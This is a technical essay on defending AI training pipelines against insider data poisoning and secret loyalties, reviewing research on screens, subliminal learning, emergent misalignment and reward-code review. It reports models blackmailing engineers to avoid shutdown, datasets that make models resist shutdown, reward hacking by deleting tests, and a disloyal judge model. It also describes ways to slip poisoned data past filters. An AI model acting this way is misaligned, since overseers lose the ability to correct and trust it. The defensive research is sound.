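Other methods use a model's activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes an example. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published one such method, called persona vectors. Given a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy, software collects responses with and without the trait and averages the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages is the persona vector, a direction in which the model's activations move as it becomes more sycophantic.

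To screen a training example, the software compares its response with the one the model would have given anyway:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the persona vector, x is the prompt, y is the training response, y′ is the model's own response, and a(x, y) is the model's activations for that prompt and response. A high score means the training response shows more of the trait than the model normally would, so training on it will probably strengthen the trait. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this score can catch examples that language-model filters miss.

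In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested the method independently by fine-tuning two small models on four datasets. Half of the examples in each dataset were bad: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. They then removed the highest-scoring examples, trained again and measured how "evil" the model's answers were. Persona vectors worked well for the opinions and the medical advice but were less reliable for the mathematics, since a wrong sum does not look evil even if training on many of them makes a model behave worse.

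Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions, an older method that estimates how each example changes the model's weights. At those speeds, a million examples would take about 39 hours, compared with 13 days for influence functions. A simpler version of the persona-vector score, which leaves out the model's own response, would take about 16 hours. Kowal and colleagues also used this version on a real collection of conversations. Training on the whole collection raised the model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the screen rated safest gave a score of 0.8, and the model followed instructions equally well.

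These are good results for a screen that takes little compute, but half of each test dataset was bad, compared with 0.025% in case A. Somebody also has to name the trait in advance. A company can compute a vector for sycophancy, but to compute one for loyalty to a particular person, it has to guess who that person is.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) identify candidate traits from the data. They use a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features, some of which match recognisable concepts such as refusal or religious scripture. For each pair of responses in a preference dataset, their software records which features are more active in the preferred response. If a group of related features is consistently more active in the preferred responses, they predict that training will strengthen that group.

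They tested the predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on a public preference dataset called Dolci and comparing its responses before and after. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much each group changed (R² = 0.9) for features measured across the whole dataset, and 58% for behaviour tied to a particular kind of prompt. The method showed that Dolci rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe. It also showed that the preferred answers to physics questions tended to flatter the user.

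These flaws were probably accidental, and nobody had tried to hide them. The prompt-specific groups often made up only about 0.1% of the data, and Bhalla and colleagues think such small groups may not noticeably change the model. The 250 examples in case A are only a quarter of that share, but could still install a backdoor. The researchers also couldn't always fix the problems they found. When they tried to stop the model learning four of the prompt-specific behaviours, they got a statistically significant reduction in only one, inventing web links in answers on sensitive subjects.

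Data attribution works backwards, from a behaviour to the examples that caused it. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* on lists of numbers that had passed a fondness for an animal from one model to another. Reviewers cannot detect the preference by reading the lists. In one model, training on the 30% of examples that the best method ranked highest was enough to produce the full preference for dogs. The ranking was less useful for elephants, and in another model it was nearly useless for every animal tested except dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues could not find a consistent explanation. Attribution also needs a known behaviour and, in these experiments, a model that had already learned it, so it is better suited to following up a suspicion than to routine screening.

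Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for traits that nobody has named. They take several datasets that one model generated for different tasks, fine-tune the same base model separately on each, and compare how the weights changed. For any direction of change, they define

inconsistency = variance across datasets / (mean across datasets)²

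Suppose four datasets move the weights by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 in one direction, and by 2, 10, 1 and 7 in another. The second change is five times larger on average, but its inconsistency is 0.54, compared with 0.005 for the first. The larger change probably reflects skills that some tasks need more than others, while the smaller, steadier one may reflect a trait present in everything the generating model writes. The researchers then exaggerate the steady change in the model and see what it talks about. In their tests, this recovered hidden preferences for particular animals.

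The calculation always produces some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. The calculation might expose tampering with the model that generated the data, but not 250 examples that an insider added by hand. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that produces a written prompt reflecting the trait hidden in a dataset, and this method has a similar limit. It worked for sycophancy and misalignment on sets of 25,000 preference pairs, but the researchers had chosen every pair to carry the trait.

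### Why most flags are false

Suppose a screen has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If p is the tampered share of the dataset, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then the share of flagged examples that really are tampered is

precision = rp / [rp + f(1 − p)]

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered examples flagged | 225 | 27,000 |
| Sound examples flagged | about 10,000 | 9,700 |
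| Precision | 2.2% | 74% |
| Time to read every flag, at one minute each | 170 hours | 612 hours |
| Flags to read for a 95% chance of finding tampering | 135 | 3 |

In case A there are about 44 false flags for every real one, which could easily make a reviewer less attentive. The total number of flags doesn't help either, because a clean dataset would produce about 10,000 and this one produces about 10,225, a difference that is likely smaller than the normal variation between datasets.

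The last row is more encouraging. Checking every flag takes 170 hours, but reviewers who only want to know whether anyone has tampered with the data can read a random sample of the flags. A reviewer who recognises every tampered example needs to read about 135 flags, which takes a little over two hours. Without the screen, that reviewer would need 200 hours. A reviewer who recognises only half of the tampered examples would need to read about 271 flags, which takes four and a half hours. So a screen with 2% precision is still very useful, provided its recall really is 90%.

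Requiring two screens to agree can remove most false flags. If two screens with these error rates made their mistakes independently, both would flag about 202 tampered examples and 100 sound ones in case A, a precision of 67%. Real screens will do worse, because if one judge wrongly flags a strange but sound example, another is likely to flag it too. A screen that uses little compute can run first, with a judge that uses more compute examining only what it flags, but the judge cannot recover anything the first screen missed.

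A company could also delete every flagged example without reading any. This would remove about 1% of the sound data and leave 25 tampered examples in case A. That might be too few to work, since the fine-tuning attack on GPT-3.5 by Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90. However, an insider who expected this could submit ten times as many. Deleting flagged examples also removes evidence of tampering, unless the company keeps copies and investigates. And the false flags may cluster in one subject, such as politics, so that deleting them unintentionally shifts the model's views.

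### How much a very accurate filter lets through

Banerjee and Aarne calculate that even a filter with 99.9% recall may not protect a very large pretraining corpus. They start from the 250 documents that were enough to install a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. At 1,150 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), these come to about 287,000 tokens. The filter lets through one tampered document in 1,000, so the attacker has to supply 1,000 times as much:

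287,000 / 0.001 = 287 million tokens

Training a model with 5 trillion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter would take 100 trillion tokens. The attacker would need to supply only 0.00029% of them, or 290 million. If the filter's recall were 99%, 29 million would be enough.

The arithmetic is right, but several of the assumptions are doubtful. The least important is document length. Souly and colleagues put the average at 1,680 tokens, which raises the attacker's total to 420 million.

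The assumption that 250 documents are enough at any scale matters far more. The largest model in the experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, and the calculation extends the result to a model and a corpus about 385 times larger. If success depended on the share of tampered documents instead of their number, the attacker would have to supply 160 billion tokens, or 0.16% of the corpus, for the necessary 160 million or so to survive the filter. Draganov and colleagues found that the share mattered for their attack, which worked as well with 2,000 tampered examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000. But they were fine-tuning models to express a liking for something, not pretraining them to respond to a trigger, so their result doesn't show whether the share or the number would matter here.

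An attacker would probably want a more complex behavior than gibberish. Such a behavior might take more documents to implant and might not survive later training. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, a backdoor that switched the model's language slowly weakened.

Some of the assumptions favour the defender. The calculation assumes that each tampered document independently has a 0.1% chance of passing. An attacker who found one kind of document that always passed would need only 250 of them, whatever the filter's average recall. Banerjee and Aarne also point out that they assumed no false positives. At a 1% false positive rate, the filter would discard about a trillion tokens of good text. The 249,750 tampered documents it caught would be mixed in with roughly 870 million harmless ones, so probably nobody would notice the attack.

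Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, which helps the defender. To get 250 examples past a filter with 99.9% recall, an insider would have to submit 250,000, a quarter of the dataset in our two cases. With 90% recall, the number falls to 2,500, or 0.25% of the dataset, which would be far easier to hide. High recall is therefore more useful in post-training than Banerjee and Aarne's example suggests, but the company has to know its filter's recall.

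### Measuring recall with planted examples

Reviewers can measure a screen's recall by planting examples that are known to be bad and counting how many it flags. Banerjee and Aarne call this canary testing and recommend it for checking whether someone has interfered with a filter. Reading the examples that the screen did not flag is a poor alternative because it takes much more work. In case A, only 25 of about 990,000 unflagged examples are tampered, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 120,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

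The number of planted examples limits how precisely the test can measure a screen's recall. If a screen flags 18 of 20, its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. If it flags 90 of 100, the range is about 83% to 94%. Supporting a claim of 99.9% recall would take about 3,000 planted examples with no misses.

The choice of planted examples matters even more. A test that uses crude insults and insecure code measures recall only for those kinds of tampering. The testers should plant several kinds and report recall for each separately, because an average of 90% could hide a kind that the screen never catches. They should first fine-tune a small test model on each kind to confirm that the tampering changes the model's behaviour. Otherwise they may be testing the screen on harmless examples.

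People who did not build the screen should write the planted examples, and write new ones for each test, so that nobody can adjust the screen to recognise the old ones. They should record the hash of each example in a sealed list before the test starts. After the test, the launch check can compare the final training files with the list and block the training run if any planted example is still there. The list also stops an insider from explaining away a real tampered example as part of a test, as long as nobody can add to the list alone.

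Testers can measure the false positive rate by running the screen on data that people have already examined closely. They should repeat this for each new kind of data. A screen that wrongly flags 1% of general questions might wrongly flag 20% of medical ones, which would be far too many to read in a large dataset.

### Tampering with the screen itself

An insider who controls the screen can weaken it instead of writing examples that evade it. Banerjee and Aarne describe how the insider could replace the filter with a less accurate one or interfere with its development, for example by corrupting the data that trains a classifier. Much smaller changes would also work, such as raising a threshold, exempting one folder or adding a sentence to a judge's instructions. A filter that deletes examples can also introduce a bias by itself. If it removes slightly more of the favourable answers about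 one politician than about the others, the remaining data will be slanted, although nobody has altered any of it.

The two-person approval rule and the run manifest should therefore cover the judge's instructions, the thresholds and exemptions, the judge's underlying model and the classifier's training set, as well as the filter program. The software should also flag any example it could not score, for example because the text was too long or the judge returned an error. If it lets these examples through, anyone who can cause an error can bypass the screen.

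An unaltered screen can still fail if authors can test their drafts on it. If a screen has 90% recall, an insider could write 2,500 tampered examples, run them all through it and submit the 250 that passed. The screen would catch none of the submitted examples, although a test with planted examples would still measure its recall at 90%. Keeping the details of filters confidential, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest, would help, but honest authors need a way to find their mistakes. A company could give authors one screen for checking drafts, keep a different one for the final check, and log every run. The log would make it easy to spot an author who tests thousands of drafts and submits only a few hundred.

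### Using a model to vet data for its successor

The judge is usually one of the company's own models, and it may be screening data for the model that will replace it. If the judge has a secret loyalty, it could pass examples that favour its principal and screen everything else correctly. Ordinary planted examples would not reveal this, because the judge would flag them.

Reading the training data more carefully may not help if the same model also wrote it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a model trained on paraphrases written by another copy of itself can pick up that copy's preference, even when the paraphrases are faithful and the text has nothing to do with the preference. The paper concludes that removing trait-related content is probably not enough, but that records of where the data came from and direct tests of the model that generated it may still work.

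Persona vectors have a related weakness. The score measures how much a training response differs from what the starting checkpoint would say. If that checkpoint already favours a politician, its own answer will also be slanted, so a slanted training example will score close to zero. The screen could then miss examples that reinforce a loyalty the model already has. Computing the scores on an older checkpoint, from before any suspected tampering, would avoid this.

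A company can also run judges from different model families and have people read the examples on which the judges disagree. It can also plant matching examples that favour many different people and causes. If a judge flags about 90% of the examples favouring most politicians but only 40% of those favouring one particular politician, someone should investigate that judge. This works only if the testers thought to include the real principal and the judge does not detect that it is being tested.

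## Why harmless-looking examples can change a model's values

Sampling and screening both depend on a person or program recognising a bad example. But a dataset can change a model's values even when every example would pass a careful reading. Sometimes the slant is visible only when the examples are taken together. In other cases, the model generalises from the examples in a way no reader would, or picks up a trait of the model that wrote them.

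### A slant that shows only in the totals

Suppose a preference dataset contains 10,000 comparisons on political questions. Each pairs an answer that favours one party with an equally good answer that favours its rival, so labellers with no political lean would choose each side about half the time. An insider flips 500 labels from the rival to the first party, whose answers now win about 5,500 times. No single label looks wrong, because a reasonable person could prefer either answer.

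The standard error measures how far a share typically strays from its true value by chance. For n comparisons with an even split, it is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

| Comparisons counted | Standard error | Distance of 55% from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 1 standard error |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 2 standard errors |
| 1,600 | 1.25 points | 4 standard errors |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 10 standard errors |

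A reviewer who reads 100 comparisons will find about 55 wins for the first party. A balanced dataset would give 55 or more in about 18% of samples that size, so the reviewer has no grounds for complaint. A count of all 10,000 comparisons would put the first party's wins ten standard errors above an even split, which chance would essentially never produce. A person would have to tally about 1,300 comparisons, or 22 hours' work, for a 95% chance of detecting the slant at the usual 5% significance level.

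Software can count the winning answers, but a language-model judge will usually have to decide which party each one favours. Random mistakes by the judge do little harm. If it is wrong 10% of the time in both directions, the 55% shows up as 54%, which is still eight standard errors from an even split. A biased judge is much worse. If it mistakes one in ten of the rival's answers for the first party's, and never the reverse, a balanced dataset will look exactly like the tampered one. Reviewers can test for this by swapping the parties' names in the answers and checking that the verdicts swap as well.

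The same approach works on supervised fine-tuning data. In case B, suppose the 30,000 altered answers are all about one politician, and the dataset has 30,000 comparable answers about a rival. A judge rates the warmth of every answer out of 10, and ratings normally vary by about 2 points. If the insider has made each altered answer 0.2 points warmer, nobody could see the change in a single answer, but the two averages would differ by about 12 standard errors. With 250 altered answers and 250 about the rival, as there might be in case A, the averages would differ by about one standard error.

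Reviewers can miss one labeller's bias if they only count choices over the whole dataset. Suppose 20 people labelled 500 comparisons each, and one of them chose the first party 65% of the time while the others showed no preference. Over the whole dataset, the first party wins 50.75% of comparisons, only 1.5 standard errors from 50%. Counted separately, that labeller's choices are 6.7 standard errors from 50%. So the software should repeat the count for each labeller, source, generating model and topic.

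More tests bring more false alarms, though. If reviewers test 1,000 groups and investigate every gap above two standard errors, about 46 of those gaps will have arisen by chance. Raising the threshold to four standard errors nearly eliminates these false alarms, but reviewers then need about 1,600 comparisons for an even chance of noticing a 5-point slant, and many topics have fewer. The formula also assumes the comparisons are independent. If the 10,000 comparisons came from 500 templates, with the same side winning every comparison in a template, there would be only 500 independent results, and the 5-point slant would fall from ten standard errors to just over two.

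Reviewers can also look for rewarded features without deciding on a political question first. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used a language model to score the responses in 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset on 24 features. The labels tended to reward agreement with the user's views, though the analysis had trouble separating overlapping features, such as explicit and implicit agreement. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns a preference dataset into a short list of written principles that could explain its labels, then tests them with AI annotators. An approver could read such a list in a minute and ask why a principle is there.

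An insider who knows which totals the company checks can balance them, for instance by favouring the politician on the economy and the rival on trivial matters. These tests are still worth running, because they take little human time and work even when no single example looks suspicious.

### Lessons the examples do not spell out

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) stresses a control experiment by Betley's team. When they presented nearly the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. The model seems to have learned something from the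 original examples about the kind of assistant that would hand over such code without a warning.

OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect well beyond code in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when trained on either kind of wrong answer, but not when trained on the correct ones. When a user needed money quickly, for example, the version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The subtly wrong answers, which a reviewer is more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones.

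Wang and colleagues traced much of the effect to a feature inside the model that represents a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the damaged models behave better. On this account, bad advice strengthens a character that the model had already learned in pretraining. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) considers the cause unsettled, because researchers have supported competing explanations with evidence from different models and datasets. It also notes that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice give directly harmful recommendations.

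Emergent misalignment is the easier problem for reviewers because someone can notice the wrong answers in the data. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the company's training monitor reliably detected all the tested datasets that were already known to cause the effect. The effect may also be weaker in ordinary data. Wang and colleagues found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

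However, a reviewer would have no obvious reason to reject a list of bird names. Clarke and colleagues took their outdated bird names from an earlier experiment, *Weird Generalization*, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 of them. The model took on a broad 19th-century persona, although the effect was much weaker in open models. The model's inference is sensible, since somebody who uses those names probably does live in the 19th century, but a reviewer checking for bias or danger would not think to make it.

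Something similar has happened by accident in a commercial product. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset meant to teach business skills, and found after release that the dataset had made the model more dishonest. Anthropic left the data out of Opus 4.8.

Unexpected generalisation can also be helpful. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in simulated agentic tasks, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar temptations, filtered so that the assistant always behaved properly, but the misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on answers in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to about 3%, or 1% with a larger set of 85 million tokens.

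A set of just 3 million tokens did equally well. In these ordinary chats, a user asked for advice about an ethical dilemma they faced, and the assistant never used a tool or faced a temptation of its own. The wording of the answers mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate rose to 19%. A reviewer who checked only that the assistant behaved well in every transcript would have approved all of these datasets without knowing that one would work much better than another.

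The proportions of training examples can matter as much as their wording. Anthropic found that Claude was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research and traced this to an imbalance between its "agentic safety" datasets, which made the model refuse prompts written in a certain style. It fixed the problem by correcting the balance, without adding any data about safety research. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes models that contradicted users' true statements because the training data contained so many examples of correcting false ones. Removing some of those examples, or adding others that accepted true statements, reduced the problem. The paper warns that post-training data comes from many sources, each with its own purpose, and that possibly nobody audits the whole.

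Anthropic calls this kind of failure proxy misalignment, in which each example may look benign but together they push the model the wrong way. It considers the danger fairly low at present because it sees no reason why such accidents would produce a model with coherent or strategic bad goals. That argument is fair for accidents, but it doesn't cover an insider who chooses the data with a goal in mind.

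### Whether people can predict the side effects

Almost nobody has tested human reviewers on data like this. The best evidence is a small study in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* by Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026). They built an automated search for datasets that read like ordinary post-training data but change a model's behaviour in some other respect. The search produced 6,575 such datasets, covering eight behaviours such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user and acting distressed. In one dataset, the everyday questions have nothing to do with distress, yet a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

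Twenty-five machine-learning researchers were shown 64 of the datasets, and four were excluded for failing an attention check. The remaining 21 each read datasets of about 150 examples and chose which of the eight behaviours training would cause. They were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many of the datasets caused several of the behaviours and any of those counted as correct. A frontier language model scored 86%.

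Those scores overstate how well both the people and the model could predict a dataset's effects. About 67% of the datasets in the study made the fine-tuned model resist shutdown more often, so somebody who always gave that answer, without reading the data, would have scored roughly 67% and beaten the experts. Much of the predicting model's score also came from this answer. On a stricter measure, which counts only the behaviour that the search had targeted, the people scored 21% and the predicting model 57%, against 12.5% for guessing. The predicting model did much better than the people on both measures, which is a good reason to have a model predict a dataset's effects before anybody approves it.

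The participants also had an easier job than a real approver because they knew that every dataset had a side effect and chose from a list. But they spent a median of only 2.6 minutes on each dataset, and a team that took a day might do better. The researchers were right more often when they felt confident, so they had some sense of their limits. A more realistic test would mix such datasets with sound ones and ask reviewers which to approve.

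### Traits that pass through meaningless data

A model can acquire a preference from data with no relevant meaning. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on what remained. The student started naming owls as its favourite animal. They called this subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open model from the Qwen family. It also works with code and written reasoning.

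They also proved a theorem about it, for a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. A simplified version takes a few lines. Let Δ be the small change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that records how much each of the model's outputs changes when each weight changes slightly, for whatever prompts the student trains on. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. Multiplying the two changes together shows whether they point the same way:

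Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length is never negative, so imitating the teacher cannot move the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer. The prompts appear only in J, and the result holds for any J, which is why training on lists of numbers can be enough to cause this. The result depends on the shared start because the same weight usually has a different function in a different network. The theorem gives the direction of one tiny step, but not how far the student will move over thousands of steps.

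Using a different base model for teacher and student greatly reduces the risk but does not remove it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this on small open models whose starting weights and pretraining they could vary separately. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did, with a median gain among them of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19% did, and the median gain was 0.8 points, though one student in this group gained 61 points.

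In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how a student model picks up the trait. They argue that telling a model to love owls shifts its activations in roughly one direction, much as a persona vector does, and that training on the model's output teaches the student the same shift. When they reversed the shift in a trained student, the preference fell by more than half. In one model, adding the shift directly did not produce a liking for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students had also failed to learn to like those animals. Different models represent the same idea by different directions, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between them.

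*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general explanation that doesn't require a shared base model. Nearly every training example, whatever its subject, makes any given trait very slightly more or less likely. These effects normally cancel out, but they add up if a dataset happens to contain more examples that push one way.

A bias too small to detect in a few examples can add up over a large dataset. Suppose, for illustration, that each example pushes the model towards a trait by 0.01 units on average, with random variation of 1 unit. After n examples, the steady part totals 0.01n and the random part about √n. With 100 examples, the steady part is 1 and the random part about 10, so the random variation hides the trait. With a million, the steady part is 10,000 and the random part only about 1,000. In experiments, models trained on selected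 parts of ordinary preference datasets acquired a liking for an animal, answered in a language absent from the data or took on the persona of an evil ruler. The effects appeared in several families of models.

Syla and Li (2026), in notes on a lecture by one of the paper's authors, point out that no model is encrypting or decoding a message. They suggest that such data brings out tendencies a model already has instead of teaching it new ones. If so, a fondness for a famous person should be easier to pass on this way than a detailed plan to serve an obscure one. Most of the experiments involve simple preferences, languages and broad personas, so they provide little evidence about whether a full secret loyalty could be passed on this way.

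Demonstrations of subliminal learning generally rely on tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). Tang and colleagues produced it while training every weight of a small model, so a company can't rule it out just because it doesn't use low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. Several researchers have suspected that subliminal learning depends on low-rank fine-tuning, and Blank and colleagues saw it only there.

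Tang and colleagues also studied on-policy distillation, which is becoming more common in post-training and leaves a reviewer even less to read. The student writes the text, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. The student learned from those probabilities and picked up the teacher's preference, even though the researchers had screened the text for mentions of the animal. A few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. Reviewers of such a run therefore need to examine the teacher, and the run manifest should identify it by hash, together with its instructions and training history.

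### What reviewers can still do

Provenance matters more when the text itself contains little information. A reviewer cannot detect a fondness for owls in a list of numbers, but if the platform logged the instructions given to the model that wrote the list, the reviewer can see that it was told to love owls. The record also has to cover how the examples were chosen. In the experiments by Aden-Ali and colleagues, the hidden effect came from which comparisons went into the training set, not from changes to their text. An author who submits 50,000 examples from a pool of 500,000 should therefore also submit the selection program, and a reviewer should rerun it and ask why it selects those examples.

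If the source is doubtful, the company can keep the prompts, discard the answers and have a trusted model write new ones from approved instructions. Rewording the existing answers is not enough, because the attack that Draganov and colleagues tested survived even paraphrasing by another model. New answers carry nothing over from the old ones, but the choice of prompts may still be slanted, and the trusted model adds traits of its own. Regeneration is a poor option when the answers came from human experts or a more capable model, because the company chose them for their quality. For preference data, the company can have independent labellers redo the comparisons without seeing the original labels.

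The most direct check is a small trial run in which engineers train two copies of the same checkpoint, one with the new dataset and one without, and compare their behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues describe such experiments as part of Anthropic's standard process for finding what causes a behaviour. Engineers don't need a theory of how the model generalises to run a trial, and it can expose a slant, an unexpected lesson or a subliminal trait equally well. However, the results depend heavily on how the engineers set up the trial.

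Trial runs should include the rest of the data mix. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers from a teacher told to answer in German, and the model never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary lists, it answered in German in 72% of its replies to one particular user. Reviewers who tested only the 5,000 lists would have found no problem. Mixing in other data can also weaken an effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes fine-tuning two base models on three datasets of harmful advice, with ordinary chat data mixed in. These datasets are known to cause emergent misalignment, but only one of the six resulting models showed a significant amount of it. The most informative trial is a scaled-down version of the whole run, with and without the new dataset.

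They should also test several checkpoints, not just an early one. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master the narrow task before they become misaligned, so a trial that stops once the model has learned the task may end before misalignment appears. Each version also needs several runs with different random seeds, because Ye and colleagues found that some datasets did not reproduce their side effect when models were trained on them again.

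A trial on a small model costs much less than one on the production model, but its results are harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues searched for side effects in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 82% of the datasets that caused them also affected a model eight times larger. Among the datasets whose effects AI judges found hardest to predict, only 53% affected all five of the other models tested, compared with 84% of the most predictable. The study measured how often an effect in a small model carries over to a larger one, but a reviewer needs to know what share of the large model's effects a small one would reveal. For subliminal learning, the small model would also need to be closely related to the production model.

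If a bad behaviour appears in 1% of answers from the copy trained without the new dataset and 3% from the copy trained with it, engineers need about 770 answers from each copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Software can easily collect that many answers, but the comparison covers only behaviours that somebody has thought to test. General questions might reveal a 19th-century persona, while a loyalty to one politician would appear only if the questions gave the model an opportunity to help that politician. A password-protected loyalty would probably not appear at all.

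Dataset authors shouldn't see the test questions in advance. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on situations resembling their own test, the models misbehaved less on that test but did not improve on a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. An insider who knew the questions could exploit this deliberately by adding a few thousand examples of good behaviour on those questions to a dataset that did harm elsewhere.

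## Reviewing reward signals and reinforcement learning environments

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training material during the run, so reviewers cannot read it beforehand. In a typical method, the model attempts each task eight or more times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely in future. Reviewers therefore have to ask which behaviour would score highest, including behaviour the model has not shown yet.

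In one way this is easier than reviewing a dataset. An environment's scoring code may run to a few hundred lines and an AI grader's instructions to a page or two, so two approvers can read every word. But training can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour. Many methods subtract a penalty when the model drifts away from its starting checkpoint. If the penalty has strength β, and one kind of answer earns δ more reward than another, training to completion changes the odds between them as follows:

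new odds = old odds × e^(δ/β)

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers about a politician are flattering but otherwise no better or worse than the rest, that scores run from 0 to 1, and that β is 0.05.

| Extra reward for flattery | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 0.05 | 23% |
| 0.10 | 45% |
| 0.20 | 86% |

The value of β is illustrative, and a real run may stop well before this limit. Still, to reach 45% by imitation, an insider would have to make nearly half of the training answers about the politician flattering, and a reviewer who read a handful would probably notice. An insider could reach the same rate by biasing the grader toward flattery by one point in ten, and the files would contain no flattering answers.

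### Reading the scoring code

The reviewer starts by comparing what the task asks for with what the grading code rewards. If a task asks the model to fix a bug, but the grading code checks only that all the tests pass, the model can get full marks by deleting the failing test. This is called reward hacking, where the model scores well without doing the task. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), environments that allow cheating, or can't be solved without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

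Reviewers should check rarely used code as carefully as the main path. If the scorer crashes or cannot parse the grader's reply, some programs assign a default score, and a high default rewards the model for causing these failures. Reviewers should also ask about any condition in the code that mentions a person, company, date or file name. An insider might put such a condition in a shared library instead of the environment, so the review has to cover all the code the scorer loads.

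Large developers have too many environments for people to read them all. Before training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran an automated check for reward hacks and for mismatches between the prompt and the reward. The check led staff to fix many problems, but it missed others, and Anthropic has not measured its recall.

A separate audit looked for environments that might teach a model to seek power. Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos Preview information about how each environment worked, then asked it whether gaining resources, control or influence would help a model do well there, and whether the task rewarded open-ended goals in the outside world. No environment scored above 18 out of 100 in the audit. Staff reviewed every environment that scored above 5, along with the 0.3% on which the audit failed to run, and found nothing concerning.

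A company could also use such an audit to check whether a model would score better by favouring any particular person, company or government. An early version of the model in training is a poor choice of auditor for this, since it might already be loyal to one of them.

### A neutral instruction that favours one person

Suppose someone secretly working for a businessman, Keller, proposes adding this sentence to the instructions of an AI grader that scores answers about public figures: "Deduct points from answers that repeat allegations no court has upheld." Keller has faced several accusations of fraud and settled every case before trial, while his rival, Osei, lost a fraud case in court. The sentence names nobody and sounds like ordinary legal caution, but the grader would penalize answers that repeat the accusations against Keller and not answers that mention the fraud case Osei lost.

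To test the sentence, a reviewer takes one frank and one evasive answer about the accusations against each man. The grader scores all four answers with and without the new sentence. The scores below are invented and are out of 10.

| Answer | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Frank about Keller | 8 | 4 |
| Evasive about Keller | 5 | 5 |
| Frank about Osei | 8 | 8 |
| Evasive about Osei | 5 | 5 |

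The frank answer wins for both men without the sentence. Adding the sentence makes the evasive answer about Keller win, so training would teach the model to avoid discussing Keller's settlements while describing Osei's court defeat in full.

Swapping the two names might not work here, though it can expose a grader that simply prefers one party. In the swapped answers, Keller would be the one who lost in court, and the grader might then treat both men alike. The bias depends on a true fact about Keller's legal history, so reviewers need accurate answers to real questions about many people.

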